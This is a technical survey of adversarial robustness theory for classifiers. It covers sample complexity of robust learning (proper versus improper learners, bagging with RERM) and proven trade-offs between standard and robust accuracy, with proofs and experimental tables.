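Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the robust complexity of neural networks whose weight matrices have a bounded product of spectral norms, and this bound also contains $\sqrt d$. Known upper bounds for the standard loss grow only logarithmically with dimension, though they assume a further limit on the weights. In the MNIST experiments, the robust generalization gap grew with the input dimension and shrank with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights.

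The standard complexity can also grow as $\sqrt d$, so the extra term can remain relatively small even in high dimensions. For weights of bounded Euclidean length, the standard complexity is about $W/\sqrt n$ times the typical length of an input, which grows as $\sqrt d$ if every coordinate has a similar size. If pixel values are around 0.5 and the attack radius is 8/255, the extra term is only about 6% of the standard one. It dominates only when the attack radius is larger than a typical input value. This bound therefore does not predict a large robust generalization gap for linear classifiers on ordinary images.

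VC dimension gives an even better sample bound for linear classifiers. Yin and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Cullina and colleagues that the VC dimension of these classifiers does not increase under attack. RERM can therefore learn half-spaces robustly with a number of samples proportional to $d$, apart from logarithmic factors, though other classes can behave very differently.

### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

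RERM is a proper learner, meaning it always outputs a member of the class. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class of VC dimension one on which every proper learner fails, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier.

For a learner that receives $n$ examples, the construction uses $3n$ points, all with correct label +1, spaced so that their perturbation balls do not overlap. Every classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at a few isolated points, called flaws, where it outputs −1. For each choice of $n$ of the $3n$ points, the class contains one classifier with a single flaw in the ball around each chosen point and no flaws in the other $2n$ balls. The flaws never coincide with the original points, and no two classifiers share a flaw.

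This class has VC dimension one. To label two points in every possible way, it would need one classifier that outputs −1 on both and another that outputs −1 on only one of them. Both classifiers would then output −1 on the same point, which the construction rules out.

Every classifier in the class is correct on the original points, so a standard learner needs no data. But robust error counts an example as a failure if the classifier makes an error anywhere in the ball around that example. If one classifier is chosen at random as the target and the data are drawn uniformly from the $2n$ points whose balls contain none of its errors, the target has zero robust error.

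The learner sees at most $n$ of these $2n$ points. They all have the label +1, so the learner finds out only which points occur in the data. A proper learner must still output a classifier with $n$ flaws. It can keep the flaws out of the balls around the points it has seen, but at least half of the remaining points also occur in the data, and it cannot tell which. On average, at least $n/2$ of the flaws land in balls around points that occur in the data, which gives a robust error of at least 1/4. So for some target, the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

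A learner with more than $n$ examples could still succeed on this class. To rule that out, Montasser and colleagues combine one such class for every $n$, each on its own group of points, and make every classifier wrong on every group but its own. The combined class still has VC dimension one, but no finite number of samples is enough for any proper learner. Replacing the robust error with another training loss does not help as long as the output must come from the class.

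A majority vote of any three classifiers from the same group solves the problem. The three err at different points, so at most one of them is wrong at any point in the balls. The vote therefore has zero robust error, but it is not a member of the class.

The perturbation sets in this construction are ordinary balls, but the classifiers are artificial, with isolated flaws. The result shows that a low VC dimension alone cannot justify RERM, but it does not establish that RERM fails for neural networks.

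### The first improper learner

Montasser and colleagues also proved that every class of finite VC dimension has an improper learner that works for every perturbation set. The algorithm runs RERM on all small subsets of the training data, each of size proportional to $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$. It then treats all perturbations of all training examples as one dataset. This dataset may be infinite, so the algorithm keeps only one point from each group of points that the same classifiers get right.

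Boosting then picks classifiers one at a time, giving more weight to the points that earlier picks got wrong. It stops when at least 5/9 of the picks classify each perturbation of each training example correctly. A majority vote over the picks then has zero robust error on the training set.

To show that the vote also works on new examples, the proof relies on sample compression. A random selection of about $d^*_{\mathrm{VC}}$ of the picks is enough to keep the majority correct everywhere. Each pick depends on about $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ training examples, so about $d_{\mathrm{VC}}\,d^*_{\mathrm{VC}}$ examples determine the entire vote. All the other training examples then serve as a test that the vote has passed. The number of samples needed is of order

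$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}\,d^*_{\mathrm{VC}}}{\eta}\,\log\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}\,d^*_{\mathrm{VC}}}{\eta}+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\eta}.$$

For half-spaces, the bound is about $d^2$ samples, while ordinary learning needs about $d$. For other classes, the bound can be exponential in the VC dimension because the dual VC dimension can be. For example, a VC dimension of 20 allows a dual VC dimension of about 2.1 million. For seven years it was unclear whether robust learning could need that many samples or whether a better proof would give a smaller bound.

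### Votes over random subsamples

Montasser (2026) argues in an August preprint, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, that the proof was wasteful. Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* followed as a preprint in September. Both papers use bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains the same algorithm, here RERM, on many random parts of a dataset and combines the resulting predictors by vote.

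Montasser's version picks a random number $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, then draws $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$ training examples. It runs RERM on this sample and repeats the procedure about $d^*_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)$ times. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each training example with probability 1/2. Their idealized algorithm runs RERM on all $2^n$ subsets of the data, and a practical one would use a random selection of them.

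In the realizable setting, both papers prove that the vote needs a number of samples of order

$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta},$$

whatever the perturbation sets are. Ordinary learning is the special case in which $U(x)$ contains only $x$, so its lower bound applies here too, and no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

Voting helps because an attacker has to find one perturbation that fools at least half of the classifiers. For an example $(x,y)$, let

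$$a(x,y)=\max_{x'\in U(x)}\Pr_S\big[f_S(x')\neq y\big],$$

where $f_S$ is the classifier that RERM chooses from a random training set $S$. This is the largest fraction of such classifiers that any single perturbation fools. Montasser proves that $a(x,y)$ is at least 1/2 for only a small share of examples, of order $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/n$. If the attacker could instead choose a new perturbation for each classifier, the error might never fall, as with the isolated flaws above.

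Before any training set is drawn, the proof fixes a rule that replaces each input with one of its perturbations. With this rule fixed, classifying the perturbed inputs is an ordinary learning problem whose VC dimension is at most $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$. RERM correctly classifies all perturbations of the original training inputs, so it makes no errors on the perturbed training inputs, and the usual bounds for ordinary learning apply. Replacing each input with the perturbation that fools the largest fraction of classifiers is such a rule, because the choice depends on the average over training sets and not on any particular one.

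Both papers are preprints, but their proofs of the realizable rate differ, and Hanneke and Shaeiri report finding theirs independently. Their proof is also short enough to check by hand.

### Why at most 60·d_VC examples fail

Hanneke and Shaeiri start from $n$ training examples on which some member of the class has zero robust error. They remove one example, train the vote on the rest, and check whether the vote misclassifies any perturbation of the removed example. They repeat this for every example and let $q$ be the number of examples with a misclassified perturbation. They claim that $q\le 60\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}$.

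A removed example is equivalent to a fresh test example, so the claim implies that a vote trained on $n-1$ examples has an expected robust error of at most $60\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}/n$. For a VC dimension of 10 and 60,000 examples, this bound is 1%.

For each of the $q$ failures, the witness is one chosen perturbation that fools the vote trained without that example. The proof compares the RERM classifiers trained on each of the $2^n$ subsets of the data.

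1. Consider one failure. Half of all subsets omit the example in question, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets are wrong at its witness, since their vote was wrong. At least a quarter of all $2^n$ classifiers are therefore wrong at this witness.
2. Since this holds for every witness, the average classifier is wrong at $q/4$ or more of them. At least 1/16 of the classifiers must then be wrong at $q/5$ or more witnesses. If fewer were, the average would be below $\tfrac1{16}\,q+\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac q5=\tfrac q4$.
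3. Record for each classifier at which witnesses it is wrong. In principle there are $2^q$ such patterns, but a class of limited VC dimension can produce only a few of them. By Sauer's lemma, the number is at most $(eq/d_{\mathrm{VC}})^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}$ when $q$ is at least $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least $2^n/\big(16\,(eq/d_{\mathrm{VC}})^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}\big)$ different subsets.
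4. A classifier trained on a subset that contains an example is right on all perturbations of that example, including the witness. Every subset that leads to this pattern must therefore omit all of the $q/5$ or more examples where the pattern has an error. At most $2^{\,n-q/5}$ subsets do so.
5. The number in step 3 cannot exceed the number in step 4, which gives

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}\right)^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}.$$

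The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only as a power of $q$. At $q=60\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, the left side is $4096^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}$ and the right side is about $16\times163^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}$, which is smaller, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger $q$, so $q$ cannot exceed $60\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}$.

The perturbation sets matter only in step 4, which does not depend on their size. The bound is therefore the same for a tiny ball and a very large set, as long as the class contains a robust classifier.

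The claim bounds the average error over training sets. To get a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a voting predictor on each of many initial segments of the data and combine these predictors by majority vote.

For some classes, a single member can replace the vote. This works if there is a finite number $k$ such that, for any finite collection of members, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than $1/k$ of the collection disagree with it. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper learner then needs on the order of $(k\,d_{\mathrm{VC}}\log k+\log(1/\delta))/\eta$ samples. The class with isolated flaws has no such $k$, because its members can agree almost unanimously at every point in the balls even though each of them has flaws. Hanneke and Shaeiri also cite a result that proper learning can remain impossible at VC dimension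 one even if the learner only has to compete with the best robust error at a larger radius.

### When no member of the class is fully robust

In the agnostic setting, RERM may be wrong even on examples in its training set, so step 4 no longer holds. Hanneke and Shaeiri also found a simple majority too crude because it ignores how close each vote was. Their agnostic algorithm uses the first two thirds of the data to score every input by the average fraction of classifiers that vote for the positive class. It uses the last third to choose the score threshold that gives the fewest robust errors.

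Let $R^*$ be the lowest robust error of any classifier in the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm's robust error is at most

$$R^*+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. Coming within $\eta$ of $R^*$ therefore takes at most on the order of $(d_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta))/\eta^2$ samples, again the optimal rate of ordinary learning. When $R^*$ is close to zero, the square root nearly vanishes and the faster realizable rate returns. Montasser's agnostic bound is worse by logarithmic factors, so the exact rate depends on the September preprint alone, which takes part of its last step from another very recent paper.

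The guarantee is relative to $R^*$, which may be high. When Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained very small networks, the networks gave the same answer for every image, which suggests how poor the best robust classifier in a small class can be. If the best network of some architecture has a robust error of 45%, a learner that reaches 46% has succeeded by this definition. For standard learning, the best network of the same architecture might have an error of 5%. Reaching a standard error of 6% can then take the same number of samples as reaching a robust error of 46%.

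### The number of RERM runs

The number of samples the vote needs does not depend on the dual VC dimension, but the number of RERM runs does. Even so, Montasser's algorithm needs far fewer runs than the 2019 method, which he estimates at about $n^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}}$ runs, or $10^{30}$ for 1,000 examples and a VC dimension of 10. The new algorithm needs about $d^*_{\mathrm{VC}}+\log(1/\delta)$ runs, and the dual VC dimension is at most 2,047 in this case. These runs are also independent, so they can take place in parallel, whereas rounds of boosting must run one after another.

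Montasser proves that this dependence is unavoidable for some classes. For every VC dimension, there are classes with $d^*_{\mathrm{VC}}=2^{d_{\mathrm{VC}}+1}-1$ on which any algorithm that makes fewer than $d^*_{\mathrm{VC}}$ calls to RERM can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, regardless of the number of training examples. In ordinary learning, by comparison, a vote of three classifiers is enough for the optimal rate.

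The idea is easiest to see when the VC dimension is one, where $d^*_{\mathrm{VC}}=3$ and two calls are not enough. Suppose the calls return classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$. The class is built so that there are two points, A and B, with the following labels.

| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | −1 | −1 |
| $f_2$ | +1 | +1 |
| All other classifiers, including the target | +1 | −1 |

A and B have different correct labels, but neither $f_1$ nor $f_2$ distinguishes them, so no combination of their answers can label both correctly. The construction contains so many classifiers that RERM is unlikely to return the target. It also places randomly shuffled copies of these points in many separate blocks, so a learner cannot tell from the training examples which point is which in a new block. An attacker can then move a test example to A or B according to its label. The bound applies to learners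 that access the class only through RERM. For half-spaces, where the dual VC dimension is $d$, about $d$ runs suffice.

A single run can also be enough if the perturbation sets are finite, as they are for digital images. When $U(x)$ has at most $k$ elements, Montasser cites a sample bound for one RERM run of order $d_{\mathrm{VC}}\log k/\eta$, up to further logarithmic factors. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had noted that proper learners sometimes need a factor of $\log k$. At radius 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so $\log k$ is about 8,700. Proper learning is therefore possible on digital images, despite the general impossibility result, but the number of samples needed may include this very large factor.

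In practice, adversarial training would have to replace RERM, and it already takes a lot of compute, which a vote of even ten networks would multiply. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that such votes might improve robust generalization or reduce robust overfitting, but they pose this as an open question and report no experiments.

### Why the Gaussian gap remains

The 2026 results are consistent with the Gaussian lower bound. PAC bounds for standard and robust learning each describe the hardest distribution for that task, while Schmidt and colleagues compared the two tasks on the same distribution.

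For half-spaces in $d$ dimensions, the numbers of samples needed for a small constant error are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Standard learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | 1 | √d |
| Hardest distribution | d | d |

Standard learning needs far fewer samples in the Gaussian model than in the worst case. Robust learning needs many more samples than standard learning in that model, but still stays within its own worst-case bound. The PAC results show that the worst-case bounds for standard and robust learning agree, but they don't limit the ratio between the sample sizes the two need in the Gaussian model.

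In the earlier worked example with $d=10^8$, about 310 examples were enough for a robust error of 1%, whereas the PAC rate for an error of 1% would be on the order of $10^{10}$ examples for either task. (Gaussian classes overlap, so strictly the agnostic bound applies, but the best robust error in that example is practically zero and the two rates nearly coincide.)

On other distributions, robust learning can be as hard as in the worst case even when standard learning is easy. For example, on the large-margin data of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the robust error of a linear classifier can be of order $d/n$, the worst-case rate, although the standard error does not depend on the dimension.

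For standard learning, natural images are probably also much easier than the worst case, since networks classify them well after training on far fewer images than the PAC bounds require. Yin and colleagues note that VC dimension usually depends on the number of parameters. Image classifiers often have millions of parameters, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $d_{\mathrm{VC}}/n$ is well above 1 and the bounds guarantee nothing for standard or robust learning. Equal worst-case rates are therefore compatible with a large robust generalization gap on CIFAR-10.

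For some hypothesis classes and perturbation sets, robust learning can need fewer samples than standard learning. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro give an extreme example in which the class contains every possible function and the attacker can turn any input into any other. Standard learning is impossible because the VC dimension is infinite. But only a constant predictor is robust to this attacker, so in the realizable setting all examples have the same label, and one example is enough to learn it.

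## Accuracy lost to robustness even with unlimited data

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, and a learner can find it with enough data. For some other distributions no such classifier exists, so even a learner that knew the distribution exactly would have to give up standard accuracy to gain robust accuracy. Several theorems prove that this conflict exists for artificial data, but researchers disagree about whether it exists for natural images.

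### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple distribution with this conflict. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature $x_1$, which agrees with the label with probability $p$, and $d$ weak features, which are normal noise around a small mean $m y$:

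$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim N(my,\,1)$$

Suppose $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $m=0.03$. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The best possible classifier uses both kinds of feature and reaches 99.95% accuracy.

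An ℓ∞ attacker with radius $2m=0.06$ can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This moves the mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the weak features have the same distribution as those of the opposite class, and their average predicts the label correctly only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign under any shift smaller than 1, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% standard and robust accuracy.

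No classifier can combine the advantages of the two. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, the robust accuracy at radius $2m$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is the standard error, not the failure probability of PAC learning. For $p=0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. Each point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points.

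### Why the cap applies to every classifier

The proof uses one fixed attack, which subtracts $2my$ from each weak feature. The proof groups inputs by the sign of $x_1$ and by the class whose distribution the weak features follow.

1. Take the inputs with $x_1=+1$ and weak features distributed as in the negative class. Without an attack, they come only from negative examples whose strong feature is wrong. They make up a share $(1-p)/2$ of all inputs, and the correct answer is −1.
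2. Under attack, inputs with the same description come only from positive examples whose strong feature is right. Their share is $p/2$, and the correct answer is +1.
3. The inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so the classifier answers +1 on the same fraction $q$ of them. These answers add $q(1-p)/2$ to the standard error and $qp/2$ to the accuracy under attack, which is $p/(1-p)$ times as much.
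4. For inputs with $x_1=+1$ and weak features distributed as in the positive class, the two shares swap. The ratio is then $(1-p)/p$, which is no larger, since $p$ is at least ½. The two groups with $x_1=-1$ follow by symmetry.
5. Adding up the four groups, the accuracy under this attack is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the standard error. A stronger attack can only lower it.

The argument holds for any number of training examples and any type of classifier. The cap is tight at $\delta=1-p$, because the classifier that relies on the strong feature attains it.

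The conflict depends on the attack radius. An attacker with radius $m$ can move the weak features of both classes to mean zero, and then no classifier is right more than 95% of the time. At a radius of 0.01, the average of the weak features in the example is still right 97.7% of the time, so it beats the strong feature with and without an attack.

Standard training also fails to find the robust classifier, even with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues prove that training a linear classifier on the whole distribution with a common loss, the soft-margin loss of support vector machines, gives over 99% standard accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training sets the weights of the weak features to zero and gives standard and robust accuracies of $p$. The theorem assumes $m\ge 4/\sqrt d$ and $p\le0.975$.

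They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that separate fives from sevens in MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels with little correlation to the label, while adversarial training used only pixels above a certain correlation. Classifiers trained in the standard way on only the most strongly correlated pixels were robust. Adding less correlated pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

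They also trained deep networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one at the ℓ∞ radius of its training.

| Radius | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of an undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.20% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Including unmodified images in every training batch raised standard accuracy at 8/255 to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. These results fit the theory but do not prove that the distribution makes the loss of accuracy unavoidable, because all the networks learned from a limited dataset with an imperfect training method.

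### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the unmodified input wrong, or it may get it right but have a decision boundary within reach of the attacker. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error accordingly:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

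The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the standard error, and the boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the probability that the classifier gets an input right but gives a different answer somewhere in its perturbation set. For every classifier, the robust error is the sum of the two. Robustness therefore reduces accuracy exactly when lowering the boundary error further requires raising the natural error by a smaller amount.

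Their example of such a conflict is one-dimensional. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between −1 and +1 on successive intervals of length $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can always move an input into a neighbouring interval, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that predicts +1 everywhere has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

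Two points exactly $\varepsilon$ apart have opposite labels, so no classifier can do better than 50% under attack. Because the second point lies in the first point's perturbation set, a classifier that is correct on that whole set must mislabel the second point. It can therefore be robustly correct on at most one of the two. Unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the label here is a fixed function of the input and the unmodified classes never overlap, but they are too close together for an attacker of this radius.

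Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method called TRADES. They derived an upper bound on the robust error from smooth losses and minimize an objective based on it:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in U(x)}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term penalizes errors on unmodified inputs. The second penalizes any change in prediction within the perturbation set, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets the balance between them. In the one-dimensional example, a very small $\beta$ leads to the classifier that follows the intervals, and a very large $\beta$ leads to the constant classifier.

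Ordinary adversarial training searches for the perturbation that makes the correct label least likely. TRADES searches for the one that moves the prediction furthest from the prediction on the original image. This search doesn't use the label, so the second term can also use unlabelled images. The gradient of the difference between the two predictions is zero at the original image, so the search starts from a copy with a little random noise added.

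As the weight increased, Zhang and colleagues' networks became more robust and less accurate. Robustness here means accuracy against 20-step PGD at radius 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 40-step PGD at radius 0.1 on MNIST.

| β | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST standard | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

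On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced standard accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and reduced standard accuracy by about 5. On MNIST, with a simpler network and a larger attack radius, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by over 4 points and reduced standard accuracy by a quarter of a point. The standard accuracy lost for each point of robust accuracy therefore varies greatly between datasets, even under one training method.

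### The exact trade-off in linear regression

For a network, nobody can compute the best standard accuracy available at each level of robust accuracy. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, found the whole curve for a simpler task, predicting a number instead of a class. The true value is

$$y=\langle x,\theta_0\rangle+w,$$

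where the coordinates of $x$ are independent standard normal variables and $w$ is normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The learner predicts $\langle x,\theta\rangle$, and the risk is the average squared error.

An attacker who can move $x$ by a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$ can move the prediction by up to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$, and always moves it further from $y$. The squared error under attack is therefore $(|y-\langle x,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2$. The prediction error without an attack is normal, and the mean absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. This gives a standard risk $S$ and an adversarial risk $A$ of

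$$S=\sigma^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,\qquad A=S+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|\sqrt S+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

With unlimited data the learner can find $\theta_0$ exactly. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one that points along $\theta_0$ is closest to it and so has the lowest $S$ and $A$. Every optimal compromise between $S$ and $A$ is therefore a shrunken copy $\theta=c\,\theta_0$, and varying $c$ gives the curve. Javanmard and colleagues plot it for $\sigma=\|\theta_0\|=1$ (after dividing out the dimension) and $\varepsilon=0.5$, for which the formulas give these values.

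| Shrinkage c | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (true weights) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 (lowest adversarial risk) | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 (always predict zero) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under attack, the true weights do slightly worse than a predictor that ignores its input. Shrinking them by a quarter removes most of the avoidable adversarial risk and raises the standard risk by only 6%. Removing the last part of the avoidable adversarial risk raises the standard risk much more.

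The first gains in robustness reduce accuracy only slightly because a small shrinkage $t$ raises the standard risk in proportion to $t^2$ but lowers the adversarial risk in proportion to $t$. With noise, the two risks therefore conflict at every attack radius, however small, although the conflict may be slight. Without noise ($\sigma=0$), the formulas show that the true weights minimize both risks as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80.

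Javanmard and colleagues also prove that adversarial training, with a suitable training radius, approaches any chosen point on the curve as the number of examples per dimension grows, though no amount of data lets a learner do better than the curve.

### A lower bound from smoothness

These examples depend on special distributions. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derives a bound for any distribution and any predictor $f$. It covers half the squared error in regression and, in classification, a loss equivalent to cross-entropy. If $R(f)$ is the standard risk and $R_\varepsilon(f)$ the adversarial risk, then

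$$R(f)+R_\varepsilon(f)\;\ge\;\frac16\max\Big\{\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in U(x)}\|f(x')-f(x)\|_1^2,\;\;\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|_1^2\Big\}.$$

The first term in the braces measures how sharply the predictor's output can change when the attacker perturbs the input. If $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are far apart, they cannot both be close to the correct label, so at least one of the two risks must be large. In the second term, $Y$ and $Y'$ are two labels drawn independently for the same input. This term is large when the labels are noisy, and no predictor can remove that noise.

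Robustness therefore reduces accuracy if every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply around typical inputs. Bahmani derives an explicit threshold for linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of unit variance. If $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\sigma/\|\theta_0\|$ for an ℓ2 attacker, no linear predictor can keep both risks near the noise level, unless the noise is about as strong as the signal. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the threshold is smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, because the attacker can change every coordinate slightly and the effects add up.

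Adversarial risk can be large even without a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In noiseless linear regression, the true weights have an adversarial risk of $\varepsilon^2\|\theta_0\|^2$, even though their standard risk is zero. But for $\varepsilon$ below 0.80, no other linear predictor has a lower adversarial risk, so giving up standard accuracy would not improve robustness.

Bahmani warns against generalizing from models in which a linear predictor is nearly optimal, and most of the exact analyses use such models. The general bound does not require this assumption, but it does not establish whether an accurate predictor for images has to change sharply.

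### Distances between classes in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that robustness does not have to reduce accuracy. If two images are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their perturbation sets do not overlap, and a classifier can give each set its own label. They therefore measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image of another class. In the table below, Restricted ImageNet consists of animal photographs in a few broad classes such as dog, cat and fish. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

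| Dataset | Smallest test–training distance | Smallest training–training distance | Usual radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Every distance is larger than $2\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation sets of differently labelled training images would stay apart up to a radius of 0.106, or 27/255. The limit is smallest on SVHN, at 0.047. To get these figures, Yang and colleagues had to exclude three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. They also excluded examples from Restricted ImageNet, which contained three duplicate pairs and two very noisy images.

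They then prove that separation is enough for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, compute

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{class } i),$$

where the distance is to the nearest input that can occur in that class, and choose the class with the smallest value. An unmodified input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. An attacker who moves it by less than $r$ leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the others, so the answer stays the same. The functions $f_i$ are also smooth in the sense that matters for Bahmani's bound. They change by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance, a property known as local Lipschitz continuity.

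Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification. The distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues fails their condition because its weak features are Gaussian and can take any value in either class, so the classes overlap even without an attack. Yang and colleagues also point out that the Tsipras theorem requires an attack radius of at least twice the mean of a weak feature, whereas the usual radii on image datasets are well below the separation they measured. Two earlier groups, one of them Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, had used optimal transport to compute lower bounds on the robust error from the datasets. Those bounds were also zero at typical radii.

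### What the existence proof leaves out

The classifier in the proof uses the distance to every image that could occur in a class. A learner has only a sample of these images, and if it measures distances to that sample instead, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such a classifier withstands every perturbation of a new image if some training image of the right class is closer than every image of a wrong class by more than $2\varepsilon$. Yang and colleagues measured distances to wrong classes, but separation between classes does not ensure that a training image of the right class is nearby.

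The theorem would still hold if labels were assigned at random, provided that no two images are within $2r$ of each other, even though nobody could learn to predict such labels for new images. Separation in ℓ∞ distance is also a weak requirement, since two images are at least 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs by that much. The measurements therefore show that a robust classifier exists for the images in these datasets, but they don't show that 50,000 training images are enough to find one that works on other images.

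Extending this finding from datasets to distributions requires a further assumption, because a distribution could contain close pairs from different classes that are too rare to appear in a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets. If such pairs are as rare as the measurements suggest, they can explain only a small part of the accuracy that trained networks lose.

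Their own experiments also suggest that the distribution is not the main cause of the accuracy loss. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 99.84% standard accuracy on training images but 83.51% on test images, where standard training reached 93.81%. Its robust accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.51% on test images. The robust networks were also much smoother. One estimate of how fast the output changes around test images was 426 for the undefended network, 26 for adversarial training and 13 for TRADES with $\beta=6$.

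Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test results. On SVHN, it raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with $\beta=3$ from 54.37% to 62.41%. Standard accuracy was 94.10%, compared with 96.66% for standard training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the robust accuracy of TRADES with $\beta=6$ from 48.58% to 52.32%, but standard accuracy stayed near 84.7%, about 9 points below standard training. Better training methods can therefore reduce the loss, but nobody has shown that they can remove it on CIFAR-10.

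### How far the decision boundary moves

When classes do overlap, the lowest possible robust error is above zero, but the loss in standard accuracy can still be small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest standard error, to the classifier with the lowest robust error. They consider two classes and allow every possible classifier. Geometric accuracy is the distance between the regions of inputs that the two classifiers assign to the positive class, measured as the furthest that a point in either region can be from the other region.

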